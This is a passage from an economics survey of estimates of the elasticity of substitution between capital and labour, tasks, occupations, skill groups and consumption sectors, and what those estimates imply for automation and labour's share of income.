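Gechert and colleagues call the definition of best practice subjective, and 0.3 is partly a judgement. The regressions show that comparisons between industries give lower numbers than comparisons between countries, but not which numbers are right. Deciding that requires the separate argument about wages and productivity across countries, which is a good one. The case for the capital condition is weaker. Its main support is that systems using both conditions give results close to those from the capital condition alone. But random errors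 in measuring the cost of capital push these estimates towards zero, and the meta-analysis does not correct for this. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-analysis can solve only problems that at least one of its studies has solved.

The two negative predictions are another reason for caution, since a negative σ makes no sense with two inputs. They suggest that adding up the separate effects of many choices becomes unreliable for combinations that few studies have used. The figure of 0.5 needs fewer assumptions and is the better summary of the literature. Both figures, and every row of the table, are incompatible with Cobb–Douglas. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates have risen by about 0.004 a year, a rate at which they would take about 175 years to reach the Cobb–Douglas value of one.

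The gap between the labour and capital conditions may also be partly real. In *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, Ruzic argues that existing work leaves out the materials, parts and services that firms buy from others, which replace labour more than capital. When wages rise, a firm can buy in work its own staff used to do, so its capital per worker rises by more than the replacement of people with machines would explain. Ruzic estimates from American data for 1963–2016 that capital per worker responds 40% to 80% more strongly to the price of labour than to the price of capital. If the response to the price of capital is 0.4, the response to wages would be between 0.56 and 0.72. The right σ would then depend on which price changes, and researchers studying cheaper machines would need the lower figure.

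### Other surveys and Young's estimate

Chirinko (2008) arrived at a range of 0.40 to 0.60 by weighing the studies, without a statistical correction. Gechert and colleagues later applied a formal correction and obtained 0.5, which falls within that range. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US*, by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), is the main meta-regression for the United States alone. Young reports that they analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found a mean of 0.54 for the economy as a whole. After adjusting for the known biases of particular techniques, they considered values between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible. Gechert and colleagues say that nobody before them had corrected this literature for publication bias, which may help explain why the US range extends so much higher. The surveys aren't independent evidence, because they draw on many of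 the same studies, and those studies often use the same data.

Young gets around the 1978 result with a different assumption. The data cover 61 American private industries from 1987 to 2021, with three inputs: capital, labour, and the materials and services that firms buy from others. As in the invented economy, every candidate σ implies a different history of productivity for each input. Young allows these histories to drift and to influence one another, but assumes that the unexpected changes in them are unrelated. An unexpected improvement in the productivity of capital, for instance, should not help predict that year's unexpected change for labour. Young's estimate is the σ whose implied unexpected changes, under this assumption, most closely reproduce how inputs and output vary together in the data.

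The two best-fitting versions of the model give a σ between 0.42 and 0.48. Young also estimates versions that constrain σ to be above one, and these give about 1.5 to 1.6. If income shares are held at their averages, the rule cannot determine whether σ is above or below one. A σ of 0.57 and a σ of 1.46, for example, fit exactly equally well. The lower value fits better only when changes in each industry's income shares are included.

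The standard error of Young's estimate is only about 0.01, but this assumes that the capital and labour surprises are unrelated. Automation is an obvious reason they might be related, since moving a task from people to machines changes the measured productivity of both at once. Young finds modest correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 between the capital and labour surprises in the best-fitting versions, but warns that these correlations cannot justify the assumption because they depend on it. Young writes that believing the exact figures requires "restrictive articles of faith". The result is still useful because it falls in the lower half of Chirinko's range despite coming from an unusual assumption and a single recent set of data.

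All of these figures treat capital as one input. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* separates information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital in a panel of European countries. It finds that information technology and intellectual property are substitutes for labour, with σ above one, while traditional capital is a complement. A σ of 0.5 between labour and all capital could therefore be an average of two different relationships, and it would rise as computers and software became a larger part of the capital stock.

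## From single plants to the national capital share

An economy can replace labour with capital more easily than any single plant in it can, because when wages rise, customers move to plants that use less labour, just as they move between sectors. Suppose one shirt factory relies mostly on machines and another mostly on people, and neither can change its methods. σ between capital and labour is then zero inside each factory but above zero for the two together. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that if productivity varies between plants in a particular way, an economy whose plants all work in fixed proportions behaves like a Cobb–Douglas economy, with a σ of one.

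An elasticity estimated within factories is therefore too low for the whole economy, and the size of the gap depends on how readily customers switch between producers. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval measure both the substitution within factories and the switching by customers for American manufacturing.

### Adding up the plants

In the simplest version of their model, plants use only capital and labour, and σ for an industry is a weighted average:

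σ(industry) = (1−χ) × σ(plant) + χ × ε

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when it raises its price by one percent and its rivals don't. The weight χ (chi) measures how much the plants differ:

χ = Σ θᵢ(αᵢ − α)² / [α(1−α)]

where αᵢ is capital's share of what plant i spends on capital and labour, α is the same share for the whole industry, and θᵢ is the plant's share of the industry's spending on the two inputs. If every plant has the same capital share, χ is zero. A wage increase then raises everyone's costs equally, and customers have no reason to move. If some plants use only capital and the others only labour, χ is one and all substitution happens between plants.

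Real plants also buy materials, which weakens the response of customers. A wage increase affects a smaller part of each plant's costs, so prices diverge less. Oberfield and Raval therefore replace ε with an average of ε and the σ between materials and a plant's other inputs. In 1987 the demand elasticity averaged 5.0, σ between materials and other inputs was 1.03, and materials had a weight of 0.52. Together these give

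0.48 × 5.0 + 0.52 × 1.03 = 2.9

Inside plants, σ between capital and labour was 0.43, and χ averaged 0.1. For a typical industry, then,

σ = 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68

Repeating the calculation between industries adds little, because χ is only 0.07 at that level and the elasticity of demand is about one. These rounded averages give an elasticity of substitution of 0.70 for manufacturing as a whole. Oberfield and Raval use separate figures for each industry and get 0.72.

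Customers respond much more strongly than plants do, but σ for an industry stays below one because plants in the same industry have fairly similar capital shares. With these numbers, it would exceed one only if χ were above 0.23. Even for χ to reach 0.2, the ratio of capital costs to labour costs would have to vary more than three times as widely between plants as it does.

### Plant-level σ from local wages

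The figure of 0.43 comes from comparing plants in places with different wages, using the Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Raval, whose earlier estimates the paper uses, matched each plant to the average wage in its commuting zone, adjusted for workers' education, experience and demographics. A commuting zone is a cluster of counties that share a labour market. He regressed the log of the ratio of each plant's capital costs to its labour costs on the log of the local wage. The method assumes that plants everywhere pay the same price for capital, so the slope equals σ−1. If σ is 0.4, a plant where wages are 10% higher uses about 4% more capital per worker, but its ratio of capital costs to labour costs is about 6% lower.

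Local wage gaps last a long time (the correlation between wages in 1990 and 2000 is 0.93), so most plants have had time to adjust to them. The 1978 result about national time series doesn't apply to this comparison, because it requires no assumption about how technology changes from year to year. But it assumes that wages are unrelated to differences in technology between places. If workers in expensive cities are unusually productive in ways that the adjustment misses, the estimate moves towards one.

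Oberfield and Raval deal with this by using only the part of local wages that they can predict from factors unrelated to factory technology. Sunshine and humidity help to predict wages because people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. So does the national growth of the non-manufacturing industries a place already had, because growth in those industries gives factory workers better alternatives. The resulting estimates range from 0.3 to 0.6, close to the 0.3 to 0.5 from the plain comparison.

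Comparing plants within the same firm gives a higher range, 0.55 to 0.65. Oberfield and Raval suspect that large firms pay similar wages everywhere, so their plants would face smaller wage gaps than those between local areas, which would push the estimate up. They may be right, but if they are wrong and σ within plants is about 0.2 higher, the 1987 calculation gives 0.87 for a typical industry instead of 0.68, which is still below one.

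They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole, falling from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. About half of the fall reflects a lower elasticity of demand, which they infer from the ratio of plants' revenue to their costs. A demand elasticity of 5.0 implies revenue 25% above cost, and the 2007 figure of 3.3 implies 43%. Their range doesn't account for spending that moves between manufacturing and services, so it may not hold for the whole economy. They cite Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi's estimate of 0.84 for the United States as a whole.

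### Short-run and long-run responses

Oberfield and Raval separate short-run from long-run responses by following individual plants through successive censuses and relating each plant's capital per worker to current wages and to its capital per worker five and ten years earlier. The immediate response to relative prices is 0.21 (standard error 0.09), and it rises to 0.34 once plants have fully adjusted.

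This is lower than most estimates from comparing places, partly because the panel contains only plants that survive. Higher wages also lead some labour-intensive plants to close and encourage capital-intensive ones to open, and comparisons between places capture this too. Oberfield and Raval use the panel figure and the weakest customer response their model allows to calculate a lower bound for manufacturing, which averages 0.35 across years. Their upper bound averages 0.65.

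| What can adjust | σ between capital and labour |
|---|---|
| Surviving plants, at first | 0.21 |
| Surviving plants, eventually | 0.34 |
| Plants in a locality, including openings and closures | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| All manufacturing, including customers' choices | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| All manufacturing, including new technology | between the value above and 1 |

The last row comes from theory. Lasting price changes may influence which technologies people invent, and when Oberfield and Raval model this, σ moves towards one but never passes it. Two studies they cite, of listed companies in the United States and in Britain, use slow movements in the cost of capital instead of wages, and both find a long-run σ of 0.4 within firms. That agreement is useful because the price of capital is what changes when machines get cheaper.

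### The case for a value above one

The best-known evidence for a higher σ comes from comparing countries. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, start from two worldwide trends. Since 1975 the price of investment goods has fallen by about 25% relative to consumer goods, mostly after 1980. Over roughly the same period, labour's share of the income that corporations generate fell from about 64% to 59%.

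Two trends that happen together prove little, so they look at whether labour's share fell by more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. They have 59 countries with at least 15 years of data and calculate one trend in the labour share and one in the investment price for each. They then estimate

[s/(1−s)] × (percentage change in s) = γ + (σ−1) × (percentage change in the investment price)

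where s is labour's share. The constant γ absorbs anything that affected all countries equally, including the global decline that they want to explain. By the share rule, a positive slope implies a σ above one. Their preferred slope is 0.25, which makes σ 1.25. Six versions with different data average 1.28, and all six are significantly above one.

Under the share rule, the 25% fall in the investment price explains about half of the five-point global decline in labour's share. With capital and profits at 36% of corporate income, it lowers labour's share by 0.36 × 0.25 × 25%, or 2.3 percentage points. If σ were 0.6, the same fall in prices would have raised labour's share by 3.6 points, and other factors would have had to lower it by 8.6 points to produce the observed decline.

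### Objections and replies

Markups could produce the same pattern. If firms in some countries gained more power to charge above cost, higher profits there would reduce labour's share even at a σ of one, and if investment prices also fell fastest in those countries, the regression would overestimate σ. Karabarbounis and Neiman reply that rising profits alone would shrink the shares of labour and capital by the same percentage, whereas across countries the two changes are almost unrelated. Adding estimated markups to the regression hardly alters σ. They accept that markups rose and that this explains part of the decline in labour's share. But they have no direct data on capital's share, so they calculate it from investment spending. With the interest and depreciation rates they choose, it is twice the investment rate in every country, and their reply depends on the accuracy of that calculation.

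Housing and self-employment make labour's share hard to measure. National accounts count rents as capital income, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, so a housing boom can raise capital's share without any firm replacing a worker. A self-employed plumber's earnings mix pay for work with a return on the van and tools, and statisticians have to guess the split. Karabarbounis and Neiman sensibly avoid both problems by using only corporate data, but corporations produce only about 60% of value added. With labour's share of the whole economy instead, the relationship is no longer statistically significant. Karabarbounis and Neiman take this as a reason to prefer the better-measured corporate data, but it also means that the case for a σ above one depends heavily on one way of measuring income.

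Intellectual property raises a different accounting problem. Suppose a firm produces 100 of value added and pays 60 in wages, of which 10 goes to programmers writing software for its own use. If statisticians treat that software as an investment, the firm's output becomes 110 and labour's share drops from 60% to 54.5%, although the firm itself hasn't changed. This would inflate the estimate of σ if it lowered labour's share most in countries where computers and software brought investment prices down fastest. Oberfield and Raval find that intangible capital makes a negligible difference to their own figures, reasoning that the income from it goes to the workers and machines that produced it.

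Glover and Short (2019) dispute Karabarbounis and Neiman's assumption that each country moved from one steady state to another with the same long-run interest rate. This assumption lets Karabarbounis and Neiman use the price of investment goods in place of the full cost of capital. Glover and Short model the path between steady states and estimate a σ near or below one. They conclude that growth in capital per worker cannot explain the global decline in labor's share of income.

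Automation is the hardest problem to rule out. Karabarbounis and Neiman consider that capital may have become more productive where it became cheaper, and they calculate that this would lower their estimate only from 1.25 to 1.20. But their production function keeps the weight on capital fixed. If cheap computers arrived together with software that could take over clerical tasks, labour's share would fall most in the countries that acquired both, and the whole effect would appear in the regression as substitution. The estimate of 1.25 could then reasonably describe the combined effect of cheap machines and new uses for them on income, but it would not be the σ that applies when only the price of machines changes. The plant data are better evidence for that σ.

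### Two readings of a rising capital share

A rising capital share can come from cheaper capital with σ above one, or from automation at any σ.

Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, divides the effect of automation on labour's share of a firm's costs into two parts. Suppose the firm spends 60 on labour and 40 on capital, and a machine takes over tasks that cost 3 of the 60. Labour loses all of that spending, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect. The tasks also become cheaper, which reduces total costs and so raises labour's share of them when tasks are complements. If the machine does the work for 30% less and the task elasticity is 0.5, the firm spends about 2.5 on the machine for every 57 it still spends on labour, and labour's share falls from 60% to 57.3%. Even if the machine were free, labour's share would be 57 out of 97, or 58.8%. For a single firm or industry that faces given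 wages, the saving can never fully offset the displacement, whatever the task elasticity. Restrepo warns that it is harder to establish which way labour's share moves in a whole economy, where automation also changes wages and moves business between firms.

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, when tasks are complements, automation raises capital's share of income and the accumulation of machines lowers it. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, capital's income relative to labour's is [β/(1−β)]² divided by capital per worker, where β is the fraction of tasks that machines perform.

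| | Capital per worker | Tasks done by machines | Output per worker | Wage | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 50% | 2.67 | 1.78 | 33% |
| More capital only | 4 | 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 20% |
| More automation only | 2 | 60% | 2.94 | 1.38 | 53% |
| Both | 4 | 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 36% |

With both changes, capital per worker doubles and capital's share rises from 33% to 36%. An economist who saw only these figures and assumed unchanged technology would calculate a σ of 1.2 between capital and labour, but the true value is 0.5 for any fixed set of automated tasks.

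Slightly slower automation would have left the shares unchanged. Jones and Tonetti credit a 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones and Liu with showing that an economy can grow steadily while the two forces balance. So a constant share is not evidence that σ is one, nor is a rising share, which some economists use to test for an approaching singularity, evidence that σ is above one.

Telling the two readings apart requires an estimate of σ that doesn't come from the income shares being explained. Comparing local wages provides one. In American manufacturing, labour's share fell from about 73% in 1970 to 55% in 2011. Oberfield and Raval combine their σ with the recorded changes in wages and the price of capital, and find that these changes raised labour's share by about 0.1 percentage points a year, because labour became relatively more expensive and σ is below one. All other factors together lowered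 it by 20 points between 1970 and 2010. If σ were 2, those other factors would account for a fall of only 7 points.

The timing supports their reading. Labour's share fell fastest after 2000, but the contribution of prices hardly changed then. If cheaper or more abundant capital explained the whole decline, that contribution would have changed a lot. Slower wage growth explains only a little of the decline. If wages had kept growing as fast as they did in the 1950s and 1960s, labour's share in 2010 would have been about 59% instead of 55%. The remainder includes the effects of offshoring, changes in what people buy and higher markups as well as automation, and the share of profits also rose faster after 2000.

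### The American labour share in 2026

Labour's share has kept falling. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% of output in American business outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the lowest since the series began in 1947. It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s (Scheid, 2026). A broader official measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure is lower partly because gross domestic income includes rents on housing.

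Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and real hourly compensation by 0.7%. In corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%. Those profits include the return on machines that firms own and any markup, so the figures don't separate the payment for capital from the rest of the gain. But such a large one-year rise is hard to attribute to firms replacing workers with cheaper capital, since the plants that Oberfield and Raval followed took much longer than a year to adjust.

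## Estimating substitution between tasks and occupations

Hardly any firms record what they pay for a task, though they know what they pay for labour and machines. A law firm, for example, knows a lawyer's salary but not the cost of the hours spent drafting contracts. Researchers therefore use occupations, robots or wages as proxies.

Occupations are the most common unit of analysis because governments survey them. But an occupation combines many tasks, which change over time. When software takes over an accountant's ledgers, the statistics show the same accountant with more software. Some economists now use language models to get data on individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and year, and call the result a "heroic measurement". In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) had ChatGPT rate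 how feasible it would be to automate each of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations. Such ratings indicate which tasks machines can do, but they contain no prices or quantities, so economists can't estimate σ from them alone.

### Capital–labour estimates as an upper limit

The usual way round the problem starts from σ between capital and labour, which sets an upper limit on the task elasticity because it also counts the tasks that firms hand over to machines when wages rise. Restrepo derives the relationship for a single product. With one type of worker it simplifies to

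σ(capital and labour) = σ(tasks) + h/(1−s)

where s is labour's share of costs and h is the percentage of labour's tasks, weighted by their importance, that firms hand to machines when wages rise by one percent. A firm that minimises costs doesn't respond to dearer labour by giving people more of the tasks, so h is never negative and the capital–labour σ is never the smaller of the two.

The gap can be large even if h is small. Labour received an average of 65% of income in American private business between 1950 and 2023. If a 10% rise in wages leads firms to shift 0.7% of the tasks that people do to capital, h is 0.07 and the last term is 0.2. A capital–labour σ of 0.5 then implies a task elasticity of 0.3. If firms shift 1.4% instead, the same σ implies a task elasticity of 0.1.

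Jones and Tonetti support their choice of 0.3 for the task elasticity with three capital–labour results: the 0.3 that Gechert and colleagues predict for a best-practice study, Young's 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7. The lowest result implies a task elasticity below 0.3, unless firms never automate in response to wages. The highest is consistent with 0.5, which Acemoglu and Restrepo used as an input, rather than estimated, in their 2022 work on American wage inequality. The capital–labour evidence isn't enough to decide between 0.3 and 0.5. The choice matters because, in the earlier example of unlimited productivity in cognitive work, output rises by 19% at 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5.

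### What the upper limit assumes

The argument holds only if people and machines are interchangeable within each task. Restrepo defends this assumption for narrow tasks, such as welding car parts or receiving and dispatching sales orders, where a robot or a program can replace a person. But Restrepo describes two exceptions, when a machine needs workers to tend it and when customers prefer to deal with a human.

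If people and machines are imperfect substitutes within tasks, the capital–labour σ can be lower than the task elasticity, so it is no longer a reliable upper limit on that elasticity. Suppose σ between capital and labour is 0.5 within every task and σ between tasks is 1.5. The weighted average that Oberfield and Raval use for plants applies here too. If substitution between tasks has a weight of 0.1, the economy's capital–labour σ is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6. An economist who relied on the limit would conclude that the task elasticity was below 0.6, when it is actually 1.5.

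The capital–labour estimate must also be long-run and free of downward bias. Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.21 sets no limit on the task elasticity because it covers only the immediate response among surviving plants. Random errors in the measured cost of capital can bias the estimate downward, which makes the limit look tighter than it is.

A less obvious assumption is that σ is the same for every pair of tasks. Capital–labour data only measure substitution between everything machines do and everything people do, but the CES function applies that estimate to pairs such as teaching and nursing, or drafting a contract and arguing a case. AI would divide the work people do now into tasks that machines take over and tasks that people still do, and substitution between the two could be easier or harder than the historical estimate suggests.

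### Capital and labour within occupations

Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, estimated σ between capital and labour separately for nine groups of American occupations from 1984 to 2015. No agency records how much equipment each occupation uses, so they inferred it from the tools workers use. For 2015, they used O*NET, an occupational database that lists these tools. For the start of the period, they used a text-analysis program on the job descriptions in a 1977 government dictionary of occupations. They then divided the national stock of each of 24 types of equipment and software among occupations, in proportion to each occupation's number of workers and the number of relevant tools each worker uses.

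The regression relates capital per worker to the price of labour relative to capital, and assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. Wages also respond to the demand for labour, so Caunedo and colleagues isolate changes in labour supply. For most groups, they do this using the birth rate 16 years earlier. The last column of the table shows their calculation of how employment responds when capital becomes one percent cheaper.

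| Occupation group | σ between capital and labour | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 0.65 | +0.04% |
| Mechanics and transport | 0.73 | +0.06% |
| Professionals | 0.86 | +0.01% |
| Managers | 0.93 | +0.01% |
| Low-skill services | 1.32 | 0.00% |
| Sales | 1.38 | 0.00% |
| Machine operators | 1.41 | 0.00% |
| Precision production | 2.06 | −0.04% |
| Administrative services | 2.18 | −0.02% |

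For all occupations together, the same method gives an elasticity of 0.88. Only the estimates for technicians, sales, precision production and administrative services differ significantly from one. The equipment figures are also rough, because an occupation that uses many kinds of computing tools is assigned more computer capital than one whose workers spend all day at a single machine.

These numbers do not measure substitution between tasks. Administrative services would have a high σ if machines readily took over typing and filing (a large h in the formula above), even if a clerk's tasks were strong complements. The table is more useful for showing differences that an average would hide, since the same fall in the price of equipment adds jobs in some occupations and removes them in others.

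How easily equipment replaces workers also depends on the kind of equipment. Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, matched the prices of imported robots to the occupations whose tasks the robots perform. A 10% fall in the cost of robots was associated with a 1.2% fall in wages in American production and transport occupations, and Adachi estimates that robots replace production workers more easily than capital in general does.

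### Substitution between occupations

The closest direct counterpart of the task elasticity is σ between the outputs of different occupations. Published estimates fall on both sides of one.

*Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) studied 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010, where employment had shifted from middle-paid jobs towards the best and worst paid. It used the amount of routine work in an occupation as a proxy for how quickly its tasks were becoming cheaper to automate, and estimated a σ below one. Lee and Shin used computer capital instead and also found a value below one. Caunedo and colleagues found 1.34, which means the outputs of occupations are substitutes, and cited an estimate of 1.78 by Burstein, Morales and Vogel.

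Job losses in middling occupations don't show whether the outputs of different occupations are complements or substitutes. When capital becomes cheaper, an occupation needs fewer workers for each unit of output, but its output also becomes cheaper and sells more. The first effect depends on σ between capital and labour within the occupation, and the second on σ between its output and that of other occupations. Employment falls whenever the first σ is larger than the second. It would fall with values of 1.2 and 0.9, where the outputs are complements, and also with 2.06 and 1.34, where they are substitutes.

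Goos and colleagues explain polarization with a model in which capital replaces labour equally well in every occupation, outputs are complements, and the occupations that lose jobs are those where costs fell fastest. Another explanation is that capital replaces labour much more easily in some occupations than in others. To compare the two, Caunedo and colleagues ran their model with a capital–labour σ of 0.82 for every occupation. Cheaper capital then changed the average occupation's share of employment by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 points in their main version and 3.0 in the data. They conclude that differences in capital–labour σ are the main cause.

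This is good evidence that the differences matter in their model, but it only weakly tests the rival explanation, because the experiment keeps the elasticity of substitution between outputs (σ) at 1.34. At that value, with an elasticity of 0.82 within every occupation, cheaper capital draws workers into the occupations that use it. If σ were 0.5, workers would leave those occupations, as the rival explanation requires.

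Because the price of each occupation's output is not observed, Caunedo and colleagues calculate it from wages and the cost of the occupation's capital, assuming competitive markets and cost-minimising firms. They find that a 1% rise in an occupation's relative price lowers relative spending on it by 0.34%, which corresponds to a σ of 1.34. The standard error is only 0.06, but a plain regression that does not isolate price changes caused by equipment costs gives 1.11. Burstein, Morales and Vogel got 1.78 with the same method after fixing σ between capital and labour at one within each occupation. Modelling choices therefore change the estimate by far more than its standard error.

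Tasks inside a firm could also be complements even if σ between nine broad groups is 1.34. A bank cannot replace loan officers with security guards, but its customers can move to an online lender that employs few of either. An economy-wide estimate includes that move, much as Oberfield and Raval's estimate for manufacturing includes customers switching between plants.

The estimate of 1.34 also exceeds the upper limit. Caunedo and colleagues report a capital–labour σ of 0.88 for the whole economy, which would cap σ between occupations at 0.88 if people and machines were interchangeable within each occupation. They aren't interchangeable, at least at that scale, so the limit need not hold for occupations. It is more plausible for tasks as narrow as a single weld, but nobody has prices for those tasks.

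### Evidence from inside firms

Data on individual firms partly separate producers' choices from customers' choices. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2019) linked Danish firms to their workers and to customs records. Denmark imports almost all of its industrial robots, and customs officials record them under a separate product code, so Humlum could identify 454 firms that adopted them. Firms that adopted robots increased output by 20%, cut spending on production workers by 20%, and hired more engineers, technicians and researchers. Their total wage bill rose by 8%.

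The elasticity of substitution σ between a firm's occupations cannot be estimated from a robot's arrival alone. In Humlum's production function, the ratio of welders to engineers equals the ratio of their weights in production multiplied by their relative wage to the power −σ, and the robot changes the weights. Spending on production workers fell by about 26% relative to the total wage bill (0.80/1.08 ≈ 0.74). If wages stayed the same, the change in weights would explain the whole fall, so a σ of 0.3 would fit it as well as a σ of 3.

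To estimate σ, researchers need to see how firms change their mix of workers when wages change for reasons unrelated to technology. Humlum controls for differences in technology by inferring them from the inputs that each firm chooses. The model uses one σ for all inputs other than robots, including materials and conventional machinery, so it assumes that a firm can replace welders with steel as easily as with engineers. This is a strong restriction for studying substitution between tasks.

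### Skilled and unskilled workers

Economists have estimated σ between skilled and unskilled workers much more often than σ between tasks, and the two are easy to confuse. Most studies regress the log wage premium for skill on the log relative supply of skilled workers. The slope is −1/σ, which researchers invert to obtain σ.

Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, collected 729 estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) from 76 studies. The mean was 1.9 and the median 1.4, close to the 1.5 that most models use. They argued that both were too high, partly because researchers discard negative and insignificant values of σ. Correcting for this lowered the mean to about one. Measurement error also biases the regression slope towards zero, which inflates σ when it is calculated by inverting that slope. After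 correcting for both problems, they put σ in the United States at 0.6 to 0.9, which would make skilled and unskilled workers complements.

The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2022), reverses the conclusion. The same team corrected the inverse elasticities, 1/σ, and reported an implied mean σ of 4 with a lower bound of 2. Researchers who prefer significant results report slopes that are too steep, which makes 1/σ too high and σ too low. Measurement error makes σ too high, but the team found that selective reporting has the larger effect.

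A small example shows how the two corrections can disagree. Suppose the true σ is 4, and three studies estimate 1/σ as 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.1. Their average is correct, and no results have been withheld. Inverted, the estimates become 20, 4 and 2.2, with standard errors of roughly 40, 1.6 and 0.5. The larger estimates are now less precise, which is the usual sign of publication bias. A correction that extrapolates to a perfectly precise study would give a σ below 2.2. This is a good reason to prefer the published result and to be wary of anyone who still cites the draft.

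Neither figure is a task elasticity. Graduates and non-graduates can do many of the same tasks, and when graduates become more plentiful, firms give them some of the work that non-graduates used to do. In the task model, σ between two groups of workers therefore exceeds the task elasticity, for the same reason that σ between capital and labour does. The draft's range would have implied a task elasticity below 0.9. A σ of 4 implies only that the task elasticity is below 4, which is consistent with nearly any plausible value, including 0.3.

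### Workers who change occupation

A different elasticity measures how workers, rather than employers, respond to relative pay. If nurses' pay rises relative to electricians', hospitals have a reason to employ fewer nurses (substitution in production), but more people want to become nurses (labour supply). Fan estimates the labour supply elasticity from changes in employment and wages across 306 American occupations as automation spread between 1980 and 2010, and finds an average of 3.12. The model has a separate elasticity, σ, for employers' demand, so the 3.12 is not evidence that tasks are substitutes.

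The elasticity of substitution in production, σ, and the elasticity of labor supply to an occupation both affect wages. Suppose σ is 0.5 and automation reduces demand for an occupation by 10% at the existing wage. In a simple supply-and-demand calculation, the wage falls by 10% divided by the sum of the two elasticities. That is a fall of 2.9% if the supply elasticity is 3, and 6.7% if it is 1.

Elasticities vary widely around the average of 3.12. Workers move easily to occupations that need similar skills. Fan estimates elasticities of 4.8 within cognitive occupations, 4.4 within interpersonal ones and 2.1 within manual ones, but only 1.10 between these groups. A data analyst can become a market researcher without much difficulty, but AI threatens both jobs. Fan finds that changing occupation let workers recover only 20% of the wages they had lost to automation, because technology tends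 to affect similar occupations together. A model with one average elasticity predicts 30%.

Even limited mobility between occupations can greatly reduce wage losses. Humlum estimates that robots lowered the real wages of Danish production workers in manufacturing by 6%, and that the loss would have been five times as large if nobody had been able to change occupation.

Mobility also affects how much output an economy gains from automation. The earlier 72-fold gain from automating 95% of tasks depends on all displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks. Fan's estimate of 1.10 between skill groups makes that figure look very optimistic if the remaining work is manual or interpersonal and most displaced workers come from cognitive jobs.

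## Estimating substitution between sectors

Sectors have price and quantity data, which tasks lack. National accounts record what households spend on food, manufactured goods and services, and price indices track their prices. By the share rule, a one percent rise in the price of services relative to goods raises spending on services relative to goods by (1−σ) percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. William Nordhaus's regressions on consumer spending, part of his tests for an approaching singularity, use the same relation.

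Because richer households buy a different mix of products, researchers add a term for income:

log(S/G) = constant + (1−σ) log(p_S/p_G) + η log C

Here S and G are spending on services and on goods, p_S and p_G are their prices, and C is real consumption per household. η (eta) measures how quickly spending shifts towards services as households get richer, if prices stay the same.

Suppose that over several decades services become 50% more expensive relative to goods, while spending on services relative to goods doubles. Households must be buying a third more services per unit of goods, despite the higher price. Price changes alone cannot explain the doubling, because even at σ = 0 they would raise the spending ratio by only 50%. The implied σ is 0.6 if higher incomes alone would have raised the ratio by 70%, but 0.12 if they would have raised it by 40%. A small error in η therefore causes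 a large error in σ, and η is hard to identify from national time series because incomes and the relative price of services tend to rise together.

### Households with different incomes

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, avoid this problem by comparing households that face similar prices but have different incomes. Their American data are 60,925 observations from a consumer survey for 1999–2010. Differences in income between households identify η, and differences in prices between regions and over time identify σ. Unusually strong local demand can raise a region's price for a product, so Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri use prices in other regions to predict it.

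One estimate of σ between food, manufactured goods and services is 0.26, and other versions of the estimate range from 0.20 to 0.33. Income effects are strong. A household with 10% more to spend buys about 4% more food to eat at home, 8% more manufactured goods and 12% more services. These effects are about as large in the richer half of the sample as in the poorer half, whereas many older models assume that they fade as people grow rich.

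Comin and colleagues repeat the exercise for 39 countries, from Ghana to the United States, with an average of 42 years of data each. They use employment by sector instead of spending and find a σ of 0.57, or 0.50 after controlling for trade, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.71. The cross-country version needs the stronger assumption that changes in taste are unrelated to prices and income. Separate estimates for rich and poor countries are fairly similar (0.35 and 0.48), which is some reassurance. Both exercises impose the same σ on all three pairs of sectors.

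### Farming and textiles

Epoch AI treats farming's shrinking share of output as a case of σ below one. Aghion and colleagues also link the decline to a low σ, but say rising income may have contributed. The household estimates suggest a bigger role for income. If a household with 10% more to spend increases its food spending by only 3.7%, food's share of its budget falls by almost 6%, even if prices don't change.

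Comin and colleagues separate the effects of prices and income on the employment shifts that their model predicts within countries. For farming relative to manufacturing, prices account for 2% of the shift and income for 98%. For services relative to manufacturing, prices alone account for 27% and income alone for 84%, which add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap. Timo Boppart, using a different demand formula, had attributed the growth of American services about equally to prices and income.

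The price part equals 1−σ times the movement in relative prices, so the 2% does not mean that σ between food and manufactured goods is close to one. With σ near 0.5, the price part can be this small only if relative prices moved much less than employment did. Farming's decline is mostly evidence about income and provides little information about σ.

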